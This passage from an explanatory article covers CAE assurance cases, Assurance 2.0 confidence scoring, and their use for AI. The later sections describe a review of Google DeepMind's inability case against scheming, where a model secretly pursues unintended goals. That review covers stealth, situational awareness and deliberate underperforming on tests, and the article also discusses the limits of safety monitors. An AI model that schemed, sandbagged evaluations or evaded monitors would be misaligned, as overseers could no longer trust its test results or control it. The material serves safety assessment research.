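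Each node in the diagram also holds formatted text. A claim node might define its terms, and an evidence node usually summarises a report and links to it. One type of link, which Adelard calls a "Dynamic Narrative Region", brings a chosen paragraph or table from a source document into the node. When the source changes, ASCE lists the differences and the user decides which updates to accept.

In the shutdown system described earlier, a new timing report would show up as a change in the evidence, but an update to the installed software would show up only if the team had also linked the software's version record to the case. Even then, someone would have to recognise how the update affected the case's claims.

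The 2015 plugin by Netkachova and colleagues helps users write the steps. The user selects a claim and a type of block, and the plugin extracts the object's name from the claim. After the user fills in the remaining fields, such as the parts of a decomposition, the plugin generates titles for the subclaims and text for the argument and side-claim. The side-claim can be in ordinary language or mathematical notation. Users can edit all of this text, and if they later change the diagram, the plugin regenerates its own text without overwriting what they wrote.

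Both the plugin and the rule checks deal with the form of an argument. In the earlier example of an aeroplane with safe parts, the plugin could produce a well-formed decomposition, but the user would still have to notice that its side-claim is false. Rushby found that ASCE itself attached no meaning to the arguments it stored. Some experimental plugins calculated confidence from how much of the evidence was in place, which measures progress more than the strength of the argument.

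Version 5.1, released in October 2022, added the building blocks to ASCE's standard CAE notation. Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3* announced a new schema, ASCAD 2.0, as the company's practical implementation of Assurance 2.0. The schema has the node types and links that blocks need, checks their structure, and adds nodes for defeaters and comments. Reviewers can mark defeaters and comments as addressed and hide them, but they remain in the file as a record of the discussion. Adelard kept the older ASCAD schemas "for the short term", so existing cases did not have to change immediately.

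The same release added a schema for version 3 of GSN, including its extensions for challenges and confidence arguments. Modular GSN needs a separate plugin at extra cost. As of October 2026, Adelard's news page listed no release later than version 5.1, so that version appears to be current. The company still describes ASCAD 2.0 as its latest CAE schema.

Organisations that use different tools can exchange cases through the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a data model from the Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards body. Adelard and the University of York are among the copyright holders of the version 2.0 specification, *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2018). Selviandro notes in *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation* (2021) that this version had no visual notation of its own. Rushby lists ASCE among the tools that can import and export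 SACM files. He thinks a common format is reasonable because CAE and GSN differ more in emphasis and style than in fundamentals. But converting a case can't supply reasoning that the writer left out, so the top step of the control-system example would still lack an argument in CAE.

### Evidence that safety cases work

According to SCSC, the main benefit of GSN is better understanding among developers, assessors and regulators. That is plausible, but Rushby questions whether diagrams help people evaluate large cases, and the same doubt applies to CAE. Netkachova and colleagues used their prototype plugin in several projects, including draft guidance for the International Atomic Energy Agency, and on a master's course. They concluded that the blocks were useful but did not compare the results with cases written without them.

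When Habli and colleagues reviewed the research in 2021, there was little evidence even for safety cases in general. The main earlier study, a 2017 review by Rinehart and colleagues, relied on interviews in which practitioners described their own experience and on published literature, which contained very little systematic empirical work. Habli and colleagues regard accounts of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes", which are hard to compare because the systems differ so much. Habli's team works at York, where GSN began, so they had no obvious reason to play down the evidence.

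Good evidence on whether safety cases work is hard to gather because few cases are public, companies can't easily share data, and controlled studies are expensive. Most other safety activities lack good evidence too, so Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases fail. They ask whether safety cases improve safety more than alternatives, such as a detailed, prescriptive standard for each industry, would for the same money. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson also raised the concern that writing a case may encourage confirmation bias, in which engineers look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook signs that it isn't.

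Habli and colleagues recommend setting out competing explanations of how a safety case changes engineers' behaviour and studying which one fits best. For instance, writing down the argument might make engineers notice gaps, or it might make them more attached to a conclusion they had already reached. A small experiment could test part of this by giving two groups of reviewers the same flawed argument, with side-claims included for only one group, and counting the flaws each group finds.

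## How CAE arguments are challenged and scored, and their use for AI systems

A CAE tree can follow every structural rule and still lead to a false conclusion. One cause is confirmation bias. In the shutdown example, the engineer who wrote that the tests covered the slowest path through the logic may also have chosen the tests. The evidence can also be weaker than it looks, because a faulty system might have passed the same tests.

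Assurance 2.0 adds checks for both problems. Reviewers examine the argument's logic, search for objections and weigh the evidence. They wait until the argument has passed before putting a number on how much confidence it deserves, according to the December 2025 report by Bloomfield and Rushby.

### Defeaters and residual risk

Reviewers record each objection as a defeater. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a paper on checking Assurance 2.0 cases by computer, mentions two kinds, rebutting and undercutting. A log entry showing that the shutdown system's logic stage once took 6 ms would rebut the claim that it never takes more than 4 ms. A slow clock on the test rig would undercut the claim, because the timing report would no longer support it, though the claim might still be true.

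A defeater can have its own claims and evidence. The team may refute it, for instance by showing that a log entry it relies on came from a different unit. Otherwise the team has to change the system or the argument, or accept the doubt as a residual risk. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, which is a full argument for the opposite conclusion. Writing one makes someone responsible for finding evidence against the system.

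The team has to justify accepting a doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby assess the risk by considering how likely the team is to have misjudged the doubt and how bad the consequences could be. If the risk is above a set threshold, the team must deal with the doubt. Minor doubts fall below the threshold individually but can add up. For example, if a static analyser cannot decide whether some pieces of code are safe and people check them by hand, ten such pieces might be acceptable but not a hundred.

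A finished case should be "indefeasible", which means that no credible new information would change the assessment. This is weaker than certainty. For example, engineers may design a system to survive one sensor failure because the records suggest that this is enough, but two sensors could still fail together. The method leaves reviewers to judge which doubts are credible, so two competent teams could disagree, and both could miss doubts that nobody has thought of.

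One simple way to score a case is to count its defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a notation from Goodenough and colleagues in which 8|10 means that the team has resolved eight out of ten defeaters. But a score of 2|2 might only mean that the reviewers didn't look hard for defeaters. The notation also doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) wanted confidence to reflect the severity of the defeaters as well as their number.

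### Weighing the evidence

To judge how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a measure named after the statistician I. J. Good:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

Here C is the useful claim, such as "the program is correct", and E is the measured claim, such as "the program passed its tests". P(E | C) is the probability of E if C is true, and P(E | ¬C) is its probability if C is false. The measure is zero if the evidence is equally likely either way, and negative if the evidence counts against the claim.

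The December 2025 report gives an example based on a model of software testing, using figures it describes as taken "from the air". In the model, a correct program passes its tests with probability 98.53% and an incorrect one with probability 33.07%. The ratio is about 3, and its logarithm to base 10 is 0.47. Passing the tests is weak evidence that a program is correct, since a third of incorrect programs would also pass. This is partly because the test oracle is unreliable. If the engineers first make sure that the specification is testable, the oracle becomes more reliable and the probabilities change to 99.45% and 13.33%. The ratio rises to about 7.5 and its logarithm to 0.87.

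With the improvement, the probability that a program is correct once it has passed rises only from 99.49% to 99.85%. Both figures are high mainly because, under the model's assumptions, the program is already about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. Good's measure leaves out that prior belief.

Once the assessors have accepted the evidence, though, they use the ordinary probability P(C | E) as their confidence in the useful claim. This probability depends partly on their prior belief, so an optimistic assessor will be more confident than a sceptical one with the same test results.

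### Carrying confidence up the tree

Bloomfield and Rushby give examples of good and bad uses of numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a number might have prevented the confusion. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, although engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

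The older rules for Assurance 2.0 are simple. If c is confidence in a subclaim and d = 1 − c is the doubt, then confidence in the parent claim is either

- the product of the confidences, c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ, or
- one minus the sum of the doubts, 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ), with zero as the minimum.

Three subclaims at 0.95 each give about 0.86 by the first rule and 0.85 by the second. Nine subclaims at 0.95 each give about 0.63 and 0.55. The result falls as the tree grows, even if the writer has only spelled out the same reasoning in more detail. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use.

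Their replacement formulas depend on how the subclaims relate to each other. They represent doubt about the parent claim as an area, and each subclaim covers part of it. Confidence in the parent claim depends on how much the subclaims cover together. The table shows the results of the new formulas and the old rules for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Relation between the subclaims | Confidence in the parent claim | Result |
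|---|---|---|
| Diverse: independent support for the same claim | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 0.997 |
| Contained: one subclaim covers everything the others cover | The highest of c₁, c₂ and c₃ | 0.9 |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate share of the risk, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.2c₃ | 0.865 |
| Cumulative: each depends on the ones before, here with conditional confidences of 0.89 and 0.95 | c₁ × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) | 0.761 |
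| Old product rule | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 0.612 |
| Old sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃) | 0.55 |

The choice of row matters more than small changes in the inputs. An assessor who treats three subclaims as diverse when one contains the others will report a doubt of 0.3% instead of 10%.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the diverse case with unreachable code. Suppose assessors are 95% confident from testing that a program has none, and 90% confident from static analysis. The combined confidence is the sum of the two minus their overlap, which the sum counts twice. If the methods are independent, the overlap is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the combined confidence is 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.855 = 0.995. Multiplying the doubts is a quicker way to get the same answer, since 5% of 10% leaves a doubt of 0.5%.

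The assessors then multiply by their confidence in the side-claim about diversity and sufficiency. If that confidence is 90%, the final figure is just under 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that diversity adds little when the side-claim is doubtful. But the figure is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so by this calculation adding the second method reduces confidence. That seems too harsh if the main doubt is about independence, because the rule for contained subclaims still gives 95% even if the methods overlap completely.

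Partitioned subclaims suit an argument by hazard. In the report's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone, and 10% from everything else, including both together. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, the average weighted by risk is 90.5%. Multiplying this by 99% confidence in the side-claim gives 89.6%. Where the subclaims depend on each other in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which uncertain quantities affect which others. Someone has to build the network separately, because the safety case doesn't record those dependencies.

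The final figure can change an estimate of risk. The report gives the formula

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

where P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is right, and R₂ is the risk without it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the argument puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 a year, assessors are 99% confident in the argument, and the chance would otherwise be 1 in 10. The overall risk is then about 1 in 900, roughly eleven times the risk stated in the safety case.

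### Graydon and Holloway's objection

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence and found that each could produce implausible results. For example, when a claim has 19 strong subclaims and one very weak one, many methods still give high confidence in the parent claim. To illustrate with invented figures, the plain average of 19 subclaims at 99% and one at 5% is 94%. Nobody should accept such a case if the weak subclaim is that the brakes work.

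Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would never reach the calculation, because reviewers must first accept every subclaim as true and would reject one at 5% confidence. This answers the extreme example but works less well for milder ones. If reviewers accept a subclaim in which they have only 70% confidence, the average is still almost 98%, so they have to check the figures throughout the tree as well as the one at the top. Bloomfield and Rushby keep the old rules as a supplementary warning, because a single weak subclaim sharply lowers the results they give.

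Graydon and Holloway also show that dividing a claim differently can change the result. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, and say that if someone splits a test campaign into ten parts, each part deserves less confidence than the whole. A simpler answer is to have the ten parts together keep the original subclaim's half of the weight, which leaves the result at 72.5%. But assessors still have to choose the weights, which are also subjective.

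The third objection concerns a method in which confidence that the hazard list is complete hardly affects the conclusion. When that confidence falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety falls only from about 90% to 86%. Assurance 2.0 avoids this problem because it treats completeness as a side-claim and multiplies the result by the confidence in it. The same drop then lowers confidence in the system's safety from 89.9% to 0.009%.

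None of these replies shows that the numbers are accurate, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe the numbers as subjective judgements. Diemert and colleagues report that practitioners also doubt that a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number". The calculations are probably more useful for comparing two versions of an argument than for deciding whether 99% is enough.

### Early cases for AI systems

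Adelard used CAE for machine learning before most AI companies showed much interest in safety cases. The 2021 templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, written for a British defence laboratory, cover autonomous systems and include an argument for a separate safety monitor. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024) applies CAE to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It uses an inability argument, in which a model is judged safe because it cannot do serious harm, in this case by helping with cyber attacks.

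In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to score one such case with Assurance 2.0. They doubted that the method could give a reliable absolute figure but expected it to be useful for comparisons. They also noted that at most two of the 19 practitioners in one study named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

One of their claims was that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. It had three subclaims: the developer detects a new kind of cyber attack within one day, updates the safety case within five days, and takes the system offline within one more day. They put their confidence in these at 48%, 81% and 56%. Adding up the doubts gives zero confidence in the main claim, while multiplying the confidences gives 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined the example in 2025. They classed the subclaims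 as cumulative, since each step relies on the one before, and found that the product was exactly right in this case.

Under their current rules, a subclaim at 48% would have stopped the assessment before any scoring. But the numbers are still useful for finding where more work would help. Raising detection to 90% would bring the total to only about 41%, so the developer would have to improve removal too.

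### The review of a Google DeepMind case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The first branch is the claim that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. The second branch is the claim, based on test results, that the model lacks at least one of these.

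Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, in a project run through the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and had little contact with Google DeepMind.

The top claim was too vague to assess. The case does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was also unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, and whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and services such as Search and Android. In CAE terms, the case needed several concretions before its argument began.

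When the reviewers checked the argument step by step, they found missing side-claims, unresolved defeaters and evidence that did not connect properly to the claims. They also objected to the "or" in the second branch, but it is logically valid, because if harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either is safe. The bigger weakness is the premise that harm requires both.

Google DeepMind supports the part of this premise about stealth by comparing the model to an employee. It argues that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found no worked examples or data behind the comparison, and offered two counter-examples in which severe harm occurred without anyone having to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5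 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes.

The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two, since the Knight Capital loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, which is enough to put the premise in doubt. Because they were accidents, they do not show how easily someone could cause such damage on purpose.

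The reviewers also asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claims were true than if they were false. They judged that the results moderately supported narrow claims about test performance, but only weakly supported the claims about what the model could do in real use. They did not publish values of Good's measure because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two members who did this work found the process valuable, but its outputs "were not directly useful".

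They gave no overall confidence figure either, because the argument had not passed the earlier checks. Instead they wrote three counter-cases. In the first, they argue that tests of behaviour cannot show that a dangerous ability is absent, especially without proof that the model was not deliberately underperforming. In the second, they question the comparison with employees, since AI systems work faster and can produce more than people can check. In the third, they argue that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation and its development process.

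The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although the case may have been only exploratory research. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing it and for being unusually open about its structure. Their favourable view of Assurance 2.0 is not independent, as Bloomfield helped create the method. They also say they found grounds very early on for rejecting the case. Even so, the main faults they report are specific enough for others to check.

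### AI in nuclear plants

In April 2026, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published two research reports by Adelard on AI, under the number ONR-RRR-133. Stroud lists them as guidance, but much of their content covers research the industry still needs to do.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains why machine learning is hard to fit into a safety case. In conventional engineering, people turn requirements into a design and the design into software, and the safety argument can follow those steps. With machine learning, the training data is in effect the specification. Engineers cannot trace their intentions through the trained model to its behaviour, and retraining the model to correct one error can introduce others.

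Bloomfield and Rushby similarly warn that machine-learning systems may lack the design structure that normally provides reasons for belief in an assurance case. The shutdown system had three stages with separate time limits, so the writer could argue about each one. A neural network used to find cracks in photographs has no separate part for cracks near welds. The writer could still divide the claim by type of crack, but each branch would depend on tests of the whole network.

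Those tests are weak support on their own. Adelard points out that a model's output can change unexpectedly between similar inputs, so good results on two images are little evidence of good results on the images in between. This affects both legs of a British nuclear case. The manufacturer has no settled best practice to follow, and independent checks of a trained model are often limited to testing it from the outside.

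Adelard recommends arguing about the whole system, including the operators, the monitors and the surrounding equipment. For example, a conventional monitor could block any command outside safe limits, and the safety case could then rely mainly on the monitor. But a monitor can only stop failures it can detect. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates a failure with a minor impact on safety functions as low risk if it is detectable and medium risk if it is not. Adding a human supervisor may not help, because the AI's output can be wrong and still look plausible.

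The route map also proposes that the nuclear industry agree on principles for AI, such as transparency and human oversight, and turn them into claims and subclaims to find out what evidence each one needs. This follows the CAE pattern, although the proposal does not mention CAE by name. Adelard warns that a system could meet all the principles and still be unsafe, so the industry also has to work out how the principles should fit into a wider safety case.
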